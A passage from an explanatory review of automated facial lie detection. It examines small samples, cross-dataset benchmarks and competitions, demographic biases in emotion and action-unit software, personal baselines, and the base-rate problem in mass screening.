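The program might also have been detecting personality. A separate program that estimates personality from facial expressions tended to score applicants who reported more invention as more neurotic and less extraverted. These personality estimates explained about 14% of the variation in how much invention applicants reported. An anxious or reserved manner could therefore account for some of the first program's success, though probably not all of it. Suen and colleagues recommend using the results to choose follow-up questions, not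 as definitive conclusions.

### Small samples and the best of many attempts

Even a properly designed test can give a misleading result if it uses few clips. Researchers often discard damaged or unusable trial clips, leaving 108. Suppose a program is right about 70% of them. The usual estimate of the uncertainty is:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 108) = 0.044

95% interval = 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.044 = 0.61 to 0.79

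The data are compatible with a true accuracy between about 61% and 79%, so another program that scored 75% on the same number of clips would not clearly be better.

The calculation also treats the 108 clips as independent, but some people appear in more than one. *Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection* (2021) counts 47 speakers in its 108 clips. If the program were either right about all of a person's clips or wrong about all of them, there would be only 47 independent results. Using 47 instead of 108 in the formula widens the interval to about 57% to 83%. The correct interval is probably narrower than this but wider than the one calculated with 108.

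Research teams disagree on how many speakers appear in the 121 clips. The usual figure is 56, but Şen and colleagues list 59, and *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* counts 58 in its own selection of 108 clips. This matters because a team that mistakes one speaker for two can put the same person in both the training and the test set.

Choosing the best of several results also inflates accuracy. If 20 programs answer at random on 108 clips with equal numbers of lies and truths, each has an expected score of 50%, but the best will score about 59% on average. With 100 programs, the best will score about 62%. Researchers who try many combinations of features and settings inflate their accuracy in the same way unless they test the best combination on new clips.

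Pérez-Rosas and colleagues reported 27 results for their 118 clips, from nine sets of features and three learning methods. Facial displays and head movements, which people had coded by hand, gave an accuracy of 78.81%, 74.57% or 67.79%, depending on the learning method, so the highest figure alone gives too favourable an impression. In Su and Levine's study, the best result among several lengths of video window was 76.92%, slightly above the average of 74.52%.

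The same program can also score differently when different researchers test it. The video system AFFAKT scored 86.70% on the trial clips in Huang and colleagues' comparison and 93.39% in Zhang and colleagues'. That gap of almost seven points is larger than many of the improvements reported in new papers. Researchers have worked with the trial clips since 2015, so the record score is the best of a great many attempts on the same small collection.

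### The charge of pseudoscience

Tsuchiya and colleagues, who wanted to detect lies in remote job interviews, tested their program on only four people, an extreme example of a small sample. They asked people to give false descriptions of images while cameras and sensors recorded their facial, head and eye movements and their pulse. The program was highly accurate, but even if it worked perfectly for all four people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people it works for would run from about 40% to 100%.

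*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) cites this study as an example of bad science. It groups the study with programs that supposedly infer sexual orientation, personality or criminality from pictures of faces, and describes them all as a revival of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from appearance. Its main objection is that researchers treat a program's accuracy in predicting a label as evidence that the face reveals a hidden trait, without showing what connects the two.

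The comparison with physiognomy is partly unfair. Andrews and colleagues quote a 1778 definition of physiognomy that excludes "all temporary signs of emotions", which are what facial lie detectors are supposed to measure. The leakage theory also makes testable predictions, and some researchers have published results that went against it. One study of four people can't represent a field that also has collections with hundreds of speakers.

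Andrews and colleagues' criticism of the reasoning is stronger, and larger samples don't resolve it. They argue that researchers can't scrutinize a theory they never state, and that a tool built on a wrong theory will harm the people it is used to judge. On the trial clips, a program can predict the labels from the speaker's identity, the transcript or the setting, and its accuracy will look the same as if it had found signs of lying. For a facial lie detector, stating and testing the theory would mean naming the movements that should accompany lies and checking that accuracy depends on them.

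## Does the accuracy hold for new people and new situations?

A police force that buys a facial lie detector will use it on people and in rooms that the developers never filmed. A within-dataset test, in which researchers train and test a program on clips from the same collection, leaves out most of this change. Even if the program is tested only on speakers who weren't in the training clips, those speakers were recorded for the same purpose, did the same task and had their clips labeled in the same way. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a program on some collections and test it on a different one, so the speakers, cameras, tasks and labels all change together, as they would for a police force.

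A new setting can shift the software's readings. Suppose a new camera makes the software overestimate the raised chin (AU17) by 0.25 for everyone. In the invented formula for the man at the warehouse, AU17 has a weight of 2.0, so the error adds 0.5 to z. A person who should score 0.50 then scores 0.62, and the program labels too many people as liars. Developers can correct a shift like this without knowing who lied, for example by comparing the average readings in the two settings.

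This method can't correct for a change in what a movement means. For example, a program trained on the televised pleas would interpret lowered lip corners (AU15) backwards in the card game, even if it measured the movement accurately.

In *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025) plotted data from several collections to see how much they overlapped. The sound data formed an almost completely separate cluster for each collection, and the face pictures formed partly separate ones. Action units, gaze and emotion estimates overlapped more, though their averages still differed between collections. Measured facial movements may therefore transfer to new data better than raw pictures or sound.

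A cross-dataset test can underestimate how accurate a program would be in use. If a border agency could find out which travellers had lied, it might train a program on its own recordings, and a within-dataset test on new travellers would then be the better guide. But few agencies have such recordings, so most would have to rely on a program trained elsewhere.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

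The most systematic comparison is *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, by Xiaobao Guo and colleagues. They used OpenFace to measure action units and gaze, and another program to estimate emotion, including how positive and how agitated each speaker seemed. They trained a small neural network to classify clips from these readings. The table gives its accuracy for each pair of collections.

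| Trained on | Tested on trial clips | Tested on Bag-of-Lies | Tested on MU3D | Tested on Box of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial clips | 62.87% | 54.46% | 54.37% | 59.41% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 50.47% | 55.84% | 54.69% | 57.43% |
| MU3D | 60.75% | 51.69% | 55.23% | 55.45% |

When the training and test collections are the same, the figures come from five-fold cross-validation. Guo and colleagues used Box of Lies only for testing, because changes of camera angle meant that the voice in many clips didn't match the face on screen. After cleaning, 101 clips remained.

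The nine cross-dataset results average 55.41%, close to human judges' 54%. The three within-dataset results average only slightly more, 58%, because the program was barely better than chance on Bag-of-Lies and MU3D even within the same dataset. Most of the loss is on the trial clips, where accuracy fell from 62.87% to 50.47% when the program had learned from Bag-of-Lies instead.

Programs that used raw pictures or sound lost more accuracy. A program that used only sound correctly classified 75.78% of the trial clips after training on other trial clips, but only 50.47% and 54.21% after training on the two laboratory collections. For pictures of the face, accuracy fell from 70.10% to 50.93% and 57.94%. These programs had evidently learned much more about the trial collection than about lying in general.

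Across all nine pairs, the measured movements did about two points better than sound. This is a small point in favour of facial measurement, because human judges do better with sound alone than with silent video. But the useful readings changed from one pair to the next, so a developer who didn't already know which clips contained lies could not have told which readings to trust. Models trained on MU3D classified 66.36% of the trial clips correctly from emotion estimates alone, and 46.73% from action units and gaze. With training on Bag-of-Lies, the order reversed, with 50.47% for emotion estimates and 58.88% for action units and gaze.

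The Box of Lies results are also hard to interpret. They average 57.43% accuracy, compared with 54.41% for the other six cross-dataset results. Guo and colleagues say the collection is imbalanced but don't give the number of lies among the 101 clips. A program that always gave the more common answer might have done just as well.

### Does adding more collections help?

Guo and colleagues found that training programs on several collections of recordings barely changed the results, though it should help if programs fail on new recordings because each collection is too narrow. They combined two or three collections at a time and tried three ways of ordering the clips during training. The average for action units, gaze and emotion estimates was between 55.66% and 56.67%.

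Even this overstates the benefit, because four of the seven tests used Box of Lies. On the other three collections, where the mix of lies and truths is known, adding data lowered average accuracy from 54% after training on a single collection to between 51% and 53%, depending on the order of the clips. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that a shared set of facial cues should produce.

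More elaborate methods did better. Guo and colleagues combined images of faces with the measured movements, and used a training procedure that favours adjustments that improve results on several collections at once. This raised the average to 59.69%, with individual results from 52.50% on MU3D to 65.22% on the trial clips. A version without that procedure, trained on one collection after another, averaged 60.78%. This was the highest average among 72 combinations of inputs, fusion methods and training orders, so some of its lead is probably due to luck. Guo and colleagues called cross-dataset performance unsatisfactory.

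Systems built on language models have reached similar accuracy. DecepGPT, by Huang and colleagues, averaged 60.11% in three cross-dataset tests, with results from 57.24% to 63.46%. DeceptionX, which Zhang and colleagues trained to explain its verdicts, correctly classified 56.42% of MU3D clips after training on DOLOS and Bag-of-Lies. Most of the specialised programs they compared it with scored lower.

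### Low-stakes and high-stakes lies

Police have very few recordings in which they know for certain which statements were lies, so it would be useful if a program could learn from laboratory lies and then recognise serious ones. But if Ekman is right about stakes, a program trained on trivial lies would learn nothing that applies to a murder suspect.

The table from Guo and colleagues suggests that the difference in stakes is not the main reason programs do poorly on new collections, though this is only a rough check. The table includes two low-stakes laboratory collections as well as the trial clips. Programs trained on a laboratory collection averaged 55.6% on the trial clips, and programs trained on the trial clips averaged 54.4% on the laboratory collections. Programs trained on one laboratory collection and tested on the other averaged 53.2%. If stakes were the main obstacle, this last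 average should have been the highest. The programs seem to have learned little from any of the three collections that applied to the others.

*Unsupervised Audio-Visual Subspace Alignment for High-Stakes Deception Detection*, the 2021 paper that counted 47 speakers in the trial clips, reports a more hopeful result. It describes programs trained on low-stakes laboratory lies, then adjusted with unlabeled trial clips so that the two sets of measurements matched more closely. The adjusted programs did better on the trial clips than unadjusted ones. Such adjustment can correct shifted measurements. But the test used the same small trial collection, in which the setting and the labels are closely connected, so it needs repeating on other serious lies.

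### What the 2025 competition measured

Competitions make it harder for researchers to choose a test that favours their own programs, because the organisers choose the final clips and rerun the teams' programs. Two competitions have addressed lie detection across collections. *SVC 2025* reports that 21 teams entered the first, and *SVC 2026* reports that 18 entered the second.

Both competitions ranked teams by accuracy and also published their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of clips marked as lies that really are lies, with recall, the share of lies that the program marks:

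F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The last two columns show how many lies and truths each program classified correctly, calculated from its accuracy and F1.

| Year and place | Accuracy | F1 (out of 100) | Lies caught, as a share of all clips | Truths recognised, as a share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 62.44% | 43.89 | 14.7% | 47.7% |
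| 2025, second | 60.43% | 56.99 | 26.2% | 34.2% |
| 2025, third | 58.93% | 45.33 | 17.0% | 41.9% |
| 2026, first | 71.35% | 63.90 | 25.4% | 46.0% |
| 2026, second | 57.62% | 7.69 | 1.8% | 55.9% |
| 2026, third | 57.22% | 11.31 | 2.7% | 54.5% |

The 2025 final was not a pure cross-dataset test. According to Lin and colleagues, whose team came second, the organisers drew the final clips from the test portions of DOLOS and MDPE. The team had trained on other clips from the same two collections, so its program had to judge new clips but not a new kind of recording.

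The published accuracies of the top three programs correspond to 374, 362 and 353 correct answers out of 599 clips. With that many clips, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. The runner-up caught more lies than the winner (157 compared with 88), but it also misjudged more truths, which offset the gain.

The organisers did not publish the number of lies in the final set. About 54% of all DOLOS clips are lies, compared with about 40% in MDPE. If the final clips had a similar mix, always giving the more common answer would have scored between 50% and 60%. The winner's 62.44% would then be about 2 to 12 points better.

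The runner-up's method resembles the 2021 approach. During training, the program also received the target clips without their labels, and the team adjusted it until the measurements from the training and target clips looked alike. The program scored 54.92% without this step and between 54.91% and 60.43% with it, across 11 settings. The highest score was the team's competition result. If the team chose that setting because it did best on the final clips, the result overstates the method's accuracy. A police force could also supply unlabelled interviews for training, but it couldn't pick the best of 11 settings without knowing who had lied.

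### The 2026 winner

The 2026 result is the most encouraging in this literature, but also one of the hardest to interpret. The winning team scored almost 14 points higher than the next team, and the two runners-up could barely detect lies.

A program that rarely marks a clip as a lie can have an F1 score of 7.69 and still be 57.62% accurate. For example, if 42 of 100 clips are lies and a program marks four clips as lies, two of them correctly, its precision is 50%, its recall is 5% and its F1 score is 8.7. Its accuracy is still 58%, because it also labels 56 of the 58 truths correctly. Always answering "true" would give the same accuracy. The second and third teams' programs apparently gave one answer almost every time.

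That answer may have been "lie" instead of "true", though the results are equally one-sided either way. The organisers' formula treats lies as the class to be detected, but their files label truths as 1 and lies as 0, and scoring software often detects whichever class is labelled 1.

*SVC 2026* doesn't give the mix of lies and truths in the final set, but the scores imply a range. If lies were the class to be detected, the second team correctly labelled 55.9% of all clips as true, so at least that many were true. The winner correctly labelled 25.4% of all clips as lies, so at most 74.6% were true. Always answering "true" would therefore have been correct for between 56% and 75% of clips.

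At the upper end of that range, a program that ignored the video would have beaten the winner. The figure is unlikely to be that high, because the second team would then have been much worse than random guessing at picking out lies. If 58% of the clips were true, as in the example, the winner could tell lies from truths better than chance, but it missed 40% of the lies and judged 21% of the true clips to be lies.

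It matters even more which clips were used for the final ranking. *SVC 2026* lists 382 DOLOS clips as the first-stage test, and the trial clips, Bag-of-Lies, Box of Lies and MU3D as the training collections. It doesn't name the collection used for the final ranking, and neither does the competition's website, SVC. If the final set also came from DOLOS and the winner had trained on other DOLOS clips, its 71.35% would be an ordinary result, since DecepGPT scored 73.23% within DOLOS. If the recordings came from a collection entirely new to the program, the result would be far better than most earlier cross-dataset scores.

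The winning team turned facial measurements into words because a neural network would otherwise have to learn what a column of numbers labelled AU12 means from the small collections of examples available. The team divided each clip into time windows, summarised the action units and emotion estimates in each, and compared the summaries with typical values. Fixed rules then turned the results into phrases such as "clearly active" or "elevated".

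A language model used these descriptions to write an analysis of the speaker's behaviour. It also scored the speaker's mental effort, conflict between emotions and suppression of emotion. The final program combined this information with other audio and visual data to judge whether the speaker was lying.

This approach suits small collections, because the language model's training text already covers raised lip corners and what psychologists have written about them. But that text also includes a great deal of folklore about liars. The model might rate someone as suppressing emotion because the description fits the popular image of a liar. That would work on game-show contestants who play up to that image but fail on suspects who don't. The ranking also doesn't show how much the text contributed compared with the other data.

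### The case for optimism, and how to test it

The competitions were small efforts, so a well-funded laboratory with a current model might do much better. The 2026 final stage lasted two weeks and the first prize was $500, according to SVC. The organisers of the 2025 competition thought the short schedule had kept teams from making full use of the recordings, and they expected larger collections and large pretrained models to improve the results.

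*ThinkDeception* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second strong result, for a multimodal language model trained specifically to reason about deception. The model scored 71.2% on the trial clips and 69.41% on Box of Lies, both of which were new to it. Most of the general models in the comparison stayed near 50% with the same instructions. Song and colleagues conclude that their model has learned a general way of recognising deception instead of memorising surface features.

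The 71.2% on the trial clips is well above chance and higher than any cross-dataset result on those clips in Guo and colleagues' benchmark. However, a language model may recognise some of the cases or infer the label from the words. Always answering "lie" would score 82% on the whole Box of Lies collection, so the 69.41% there is impressive only if Song and colleagues tested a more balanced selection.

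The evidence that larger collections help is mixed. For the 2025 runner-up, training on both DOLOS and MDPE worked better than training on either alone, but the test clips came from those same collections. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the extra data came from other settings and didn't help. A detector for police interviews might therefore improve with more recordings of police interviews but might not with more game shows.

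In a convincing replication, a separate group would run the 2026 winner's program, unchanged and with the threshold already set by its developers, on recordings that had never been online. *PRISM*, by Jiaquan Yu and colleagues, probably describes that program, since the other two deception-detection methods in CVF's *The 2nd International Workshop & Challenge on Subtle Visual Computing @CVPR 2026* (2026) match the second and third teams. Statements in the recordings would have to be labeled true or false based on evidence about each one, such as phone records that contradict an alibi, and not on a verdict.

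The number of people matters more than the number of clips. With one statement each from about 320 people, an accuracy of 71% would have a margin of error of five points, small enough to distinguish it from the 58% scored by always guessing the more common answer. The researchers would publish the results for lies and truths separately, so that readers would not have to work them out from an F1 score.

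Researchers would also need to run the program without the facial data, and to compare it with simple programs that received only the transcript, the length of the answer or a picture of the room. If any of these did as well as the full program, facial data would not explain its accuracy. Finally, the accuracy would have to hold in a second setting with different questions and different reasons to lie.

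## Whose faces are misread?

An accuracy figure averages over everyone in a test, so a program with a respectable score may still misjudge some kinds of people far more often than others. The software may measure the face wrongly, for example by reading a lined forehead as lowered brows (AU4). Or it may measure the face correctly but misinterpret the movement, because it means something different in this person than in the people the program was trained on. More varied training pictures can reduce measurement errors but help less with errors of interpretation.

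### Gender as a shortcut

In the trial clips, a program can go wrong without misreading any movement, because most of the women's clips are lies and most of the men's are truths. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, gives percentages that correspond to these counts:

| | Clips | Lies | Truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76 | 49 | 27 |
| Men | 45 | 12 | 33 |

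A program that answered "lie" for every woman and "truth" for every man would be right on 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%. Ngô and colleagues count 21 women and 35 men, so each woman appears in 3.6 clips on average and each man in 1.3. A program that memorised a few women's faces would therefore gain from the same imbalance.

In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya tested this shortcut by training a classifier to recognise the speaker's sex instead of lies. They then counted everyone it classified as a woman as a liar and everyone it classified as a man as truthful. Using measurements of how points in the picture moved, this classifier was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a classifier trained in the usual way on the lie and truth labels.

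The ordinary classifier had still learned something the sex classifier had not. It scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truth 69.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the sex classifier. Mambreyan also tried seven learning methods on facial expressions that people had coded by hand. Verdicts based on predicted sex were right 60% to 65% of the time, while those from ordinary training were right 72% to 78% of the time. Since even perfect recognition of sex would score only 68%, the ordinary programs must have used something else, such as the speaker's identity or genuine signs of lying. The experiment proves that sex is a strong shortcut, but not that every program uses it. Scoring the women's and men's clips separately would be a more direct check, because sex can't help distinguish lies from truths within either group.

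Mambreyan and Punskaya found a similar bias in the Bag-of-Lies dataset, and leading techniques did no better than chance on a dataset without it. In the MU3D dataset, 20 Black women, 20 Black men, 20 White women and 20 White men each told two lies and two truths, so neither sex nor race predicts whether a speaker is lying (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022, *Can lies be faked?*). The neural network from Miah and colleagues, which did well on the trial clips, was also close to chance on MU3D.

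The shortcut can also do worse than guessing in a new setting. In the trial clips that Camara and colleagues used, 35.3% of the women's clips and 78.6% of the men's were truthful. In their version of Box of Lies, the figures were 53.3% and 39.6%. A rule that labels every woman a liar and every man truthful would therefore be 70% accurate on the trial clips but 43% accurate on Box of Lies. It would also fail on the televised pleas, where most of the liars were men.

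Replacing pictures with muscle readings doesn't hide a speaker's gender from a program. *Mitigation of gender bias in automatic facial non-verbal behaviors generation* (2024) reports that a small neural network recognised gender from facial behaviour alone about 86% of the time. The readings may be equally accurate for both sexes. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) tested OpenFace on only two movements, using 24,600 images, and found that it was right about raised cheeks (AU6) in 86% of cases and raised lip corners (AU12) in 89%, for both men and women.

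### The same game show in four countries

Huang and colleagues used their clips from *To Tell the Truth* to test whether a program trained in one country works in another. The show suits this test because contestants everywhere tell the same kind of lie. The table shows DecepGPT's accuracy for each pair of countries.

| Trained on | Tested on US (876 clips) | Tested on Germany (702) | Tested on Vietnam (66) | Tested on Bulgaria (51) |
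|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 64.65% | 59.50% | 57.58% | 63.00% |
| Germany | 57.00% | 61.11% | 56.06% | 60.78% |
| Vietnam | 55.48% | 54.87% | 63.10% | 58.82% |
| Bulgaria | 58.19% | 56.45% | 54.55% | 61.46% |

The program's accuracy averaged 62.58% within a country and 57.69% across countries. Huang and colleagues describe the second figure as stable, but every result in the table is below the 66.7% that a program would get by always answering "lie".

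That comparison would be unfair if the researchers had tested on equal numbers of lies and truths. They don't describe any rebalancing, and the cross-country scores for Vietnam match 38, 37 and 36 correct answers out of all 66 clips, so they probably kept the original mix of two lies to each truth. But the German accuracy of 61.11% and F1 score of 53.33 can't both be right if two thirds of the German clips were lies and F1 measures the detection of lies. Either the German F1 score measures the detection of truths, or the mix was different.

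A program can score below 66.7% and still have some ability to tell lies from truths. Judging from its accuracy and F1 score on the American clips, DecepGPT caught about 73% of the lies and recognised 49% of the truths. These average 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The five-point drop between countries doesn't reliably measure the effect of culture. The Vietnamese and Bulgarian scores come from only 66 and 51 clips, so their margins of error are 12 or 13 points. Between the two large collections, accuracy on American clips fell by almost eight points when the program was trained on German clips, but accuracy on German clips fell by less than two points when it was trained on American ones. The language changed along with the culture, and the studios and camera work probably did too. DecepGPT also uses audio of the contestants, and according to the researchers' analysis, it relied mostly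 on video for Americans and mostly on sound for Vietnamese speakers. The test therefore can't show whether facial signs of lying carry over from one country to another.

Human interviewers may also misjudge people whose manners are unfamiliar. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (Lim, Young and Brewer, 2021) describes a theory that people become suspicious of any behaviour that breaks the norms they expect. If the theory is right, a traveller who follows their home country's rules about eye contact or smiling could look dishonest without showing any supposed sign of lying.

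### Older faces

Many lie detectors use estimates of emotion as inputs, so errors in those estimates can lead to wrong judgements about honesty. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five emotion-recognition programs on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults posing six expressions. All five were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31.

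Each program had been trained on one of two large collections of internet photographs, AffectNet or RAF-DB, and its mistakes depended on which one. The table shows how many points of accuracy people and programs lost on older faces.

| Expression | Programs trained on AffectNet | Programs trained on RAF-DB | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60.7 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | 37.3 | 1.9 |
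| Anger | gained 2.2 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| Disgust | 1.3 | 30.5 | 13.1 |
| Sadness | 10.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

The AffectNet programs mistook older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones 62% of the time. They could therefore label an older witness as upset when the witness was only listening to a question.

Wang also separated the effect of the faces from that of the software. Human raters of every age found older faces harder to read, and overall they scored 8.6 points lower on them. A simple program that used only the positions of points on the face scored 8.3 lower. Older people's expressions therefore seem somewhat harder to tell apart, for both people and software. The emotion programs lost far more than people did on particular expressions, but most of that loss could be fixed. When Wang retrained only the last step of each program on older faces, the gap between the age groups shrank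 to about four points or less, because the earlier steps had already captured the necessary information and the last step had used it badly.

The photographs were posed, so the gap might differ in real conversation. Audits also disagree about how much age matters. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) cites a test in which four commercial systems, given the same photographs, also did worst on older people. *Faces of Fairness* (2025) found that differences between age groups were generally the smallest it measured and those between races the largest. A developer would need to test the particular program on the people it will judge.

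### Skin tone and ethnicity

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, ran two emotion-recognition programs on a large collection of photographs that observers had labeled by race. They then examined faces the programs had marked as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, and judged for themselves whether each person was smiling or neutral.

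| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

When the programs reported a negative emotion, they were often wrong about White people and usually wrong about everyone else in the table. The shares of wrong reports also depend on how often each group smiled in the photographs, so they are not error rates for the groups. They still matter for screening, because a guard who saw "anger" on the display would have much less reason to believe it about a Black or Indian traveller than about a White one.

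Darker skin alone does not explain which faces are misread. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five programs on pictures of children and found almost identical scores for Black and White children (0.60 and 0.61 out of 1), but lower scores for South Asian children. An open mouth had a much larger effect, lowering the score from 0.69 to 0.46. The audit suggests that the adult pictures used to train the programs rarely showed a dropped jaw except with surprise. That would be a serious weakness in an interview, because people open their mouths to talk.

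There is less evidence about action units than about emotions. Errors may come from the human coding that the software learns from. *From Deception to Perception* (2025), which studied judgments of pain, reports that raters gave White faces higher scores for lowered brows (AU4) and Black faces higher scores for a raised upper lip (AU10). They gave older faces higher scores for every movement. Trained FACS coders may be less prone to this bias, but a program that learned from biased scores would reproduce the bias and still appear accurate when tested against those scores.

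Another source of error is the small number of people in the training collections. *DeepFN* (2021) reports that two standard collections, BP4D and DISFA, contain 41 and 27 people. According to Wu and colleagues, the action-unit detector in OpenFace 3.0 was trained on only these two. Together they hold hundreds of thousands of images but show at most 68 people, so an ethnic group may be represented by only a handful of faces.

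In *Remote Data Collection During a Pandemic*, OpenFace's average confidence score for detecting the face was 77% for 11 African American children and 87% for 57 White children. The difference was not statistically significant, but 11 children are too few to rule out a real gap of that size.

Some developers of lie detectors have acknowledged the problem. In *Deception in the Eyes of Deceiver*, Khan, Crockett and colleagues describe a system inspired by iBorderCtrl, a European research project on border checks. They were still collecting data on the effects of gender and ethnicity, and asked readers to treat their observations as pointers for future work.

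### Faces that move differently

Even within one age group and culture, some people have lively faces and others barely move theirs. A program that has learned to associate little movement with lying will flag people with still faces as possible liars whatever they say, even if it measures their movements correctly.

Autism provides the best evidence that honest people can look deceptive. Lim and colleagues filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults answering questions about an envelope containing $20. None had taken the money, and all truthfully said so. Another 1,410 people each watched one video and rated either the speaker's truthfulness or their credibility. They judged the autistic speakers more deceptive and less credible.

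In *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, Logos, Lim and colleagues (2025) report that coders found no significant difference between the two groups in any of the five behaviours they counted. Averted eyes, fidgeting or a flat expression therefore don't seem to explain the ratings. However, the overall impressions of psychologists who didn't know the diagnoses did predict them, so the raters had evidently reacted to something in the speakers' manner that the coders' list didn't capture. A neural network that learns its own features might pick up the same thing, and checking the list wouldn't reveal it.

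How often autistic people lie does little to justify this extra suspicion. *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations* found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in their self-reported inclination to lie. Context can also correct a human judge's impression. In an experiment cited by Lim and colleagues, mock jurors who knew that a defendant was autistic considered him more honest than jurors who didn't know. A program that analyzes only the face doesn't have this information.

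Medical conditions and cosmetic treatments can affect the very movements that researchers have proposed as signs of lying:

| Condition | Effect on the face | How it could mislead a program |
|---|---|---|
| Facial palsy | weakens muscles, usually on one side | the two sides move out of step, as they did during lies in the game-show study |
| Parkinson's disease | often reduces spontaneous expression | the face shows little of the sadness or fear the program expects |
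| Botulinum toxin injections for frown lines | weaken the muscles that lower the brows (AU4) | the person can't fully make a movement that honest relatives made more often in the televised pleas |
| Fatigue | makes the eyelids droop and changes blinking | the program mistakes tiredness for a reaction to the question |

The last column is inferred from earlier findings, not from tests on patients. Software trained on symmetrical faces may misplace its landmarks on a face with palsy, which is a measurement error. It could also correctly record that a man with Parkinson's disease didn't smile or frown, but treating his stillness as evidence about honesty would be a mistake.

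Anxiety is harder to separate from the other conditions. Logos and colleagues note that it often accompanies autism, and that depression, anxiety and stress may come with reduced emotional expression, more repetitive movement and memory errors. An anxious witness could therefore show unusual facial expressions and tell an inconsistent story for reasons unrelated to lying.

### Comparing people with themselves

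The usual proposal for handling such differences is to compare each person with their own baseline. An interviewer first records the person's face during presumably honest answers, then looks for changes when asking about the matter under investigation.

*Automated Dyadic Data Recorder (ADDR) Framework and Analysis of Facial Cues* describes an experiment built around this method. In 151 online interviews, one participant looked at a photograph and then either described it truthfully or pretended it showed something else. Before that, the interviewer asked five baseline questions, which everyone had to answer honestly. They covered different states of mind:

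- "Am I wearing glasses or not?" (normal conversation)
- "What type of computer system are you using?" (slight confusion)
- "What color clothes did you wear yesterday?" (memory)
- "What is 12 + 19?" (calculation)
- whether the person had ever stolen anything, and what (discomfort)

This is better than a few minutes of small talk, because a liar who is concentrating may look like someone doing mental arithmetic. Polygraph examiners similarly compare answers about the crime with answers to neutral questions and to uncomfortable questions about something else.

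An invented example shows what a baseline corrects. Suppose a program flags anyone whose AU4 reading averages more than 1.0.

| | Neutral questions | Question about the warehouse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a lined brow | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Man with a smooth brow | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The fixed cut-off flags the woman even though her face has hardly changed. Comparing each person with their own baseline clears her and draws attention to the man. Subtracting the baseline removes any constant error, whether from wrinkles, a naturally downturned mouth or the camera. It also removes much of what identifies the speaker, which makes some shortcuts harder to use.

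Subtracting a person's baseline doesn't remove differences in how faces move. Wang's simple program measured every expression as a change from the same person's neutral photograph, and it still scored 8.3 points lower on older people. A man whose face moves little will show only a small change, whether he is lying or upset. Subtraction can also add noise. If two readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.20, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.20²), or 0.28. A longer baseline recording reduces the baseline's share of this error, but the reading from a short answer to the crucial question remains noisy.

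The deeper difficulty is that the man in the example may be frowning because he is trying to remember which Friday the detective means. What the camera records is a sum:

change = effect of lying + effect of the question + measurement error

When a person answers honestly, lying contributes nothing to the change from baseline, but the change in questions may contribute a lot. Questions about a crime are usually harder, more personal and more threatening than questions about clothes or computers, and being accused adds further stress. A baseline from relaxed conversation would therefore make an honest person's change of mood look like a sign of lying. A stressful baseline question, such as one about an old theft, is a closer match, but the interviewer has to guess whether it troubles the person as much as the present accusation and whether the person answered it honestly.

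The evidence that baselines help is modest. In Bond and DePaulo's data, seeing the speaker beforehand raised judges' accuracy by less than four points. In the online interviews, people who lied about the photograph smiled only slightly more than people who told the truth (effect size d < 0.10).

The interviewers' faces differed more. They raised their lip corners more often when the other person was lying (d = 0.40), although they didn't know who was lying, and they returned a larger share of liars' smiles (d = 0.53). These differences came from a partly exploratory study and need replication. But if people in conversation respond to each other's expressions, a suspect's departure from baseline may also be a response to a change in the interviewer.

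## What happens when many people are screened for lies?

At an airport or a land border, almost everyone who answers an official's questions is harmless. Even a fairly accurate lie detector will therefore flag many more honest people than dangerous ones. The number to look at is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really are lying:

PPV = liars flagged ÷ (liars flagged + honest people flagged)

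Suppose 10 of 100,000 travellers are hiding a harmful plan, the rest have nothing to hide, and a test is right 75% of the time for both liars and truth-tellers.

liars flagged = 10 × 0.75 = 7.5

honest people flagged = 99,990 × 0.25 = 24,997.5

PPV = 7.5 ÷ 25,005 = 0.0003, or 0.03%

The test catches about 8 of the 10 and flags about 25,000 innocent people. Only one flag in about 3,300 is right. The same test looks very different when lying is common:

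| Liars among 100,000 people | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 24,998 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 24,750 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 22,500 | 25% |
| 50,000 | 37,500 | 12,500 | 75% |

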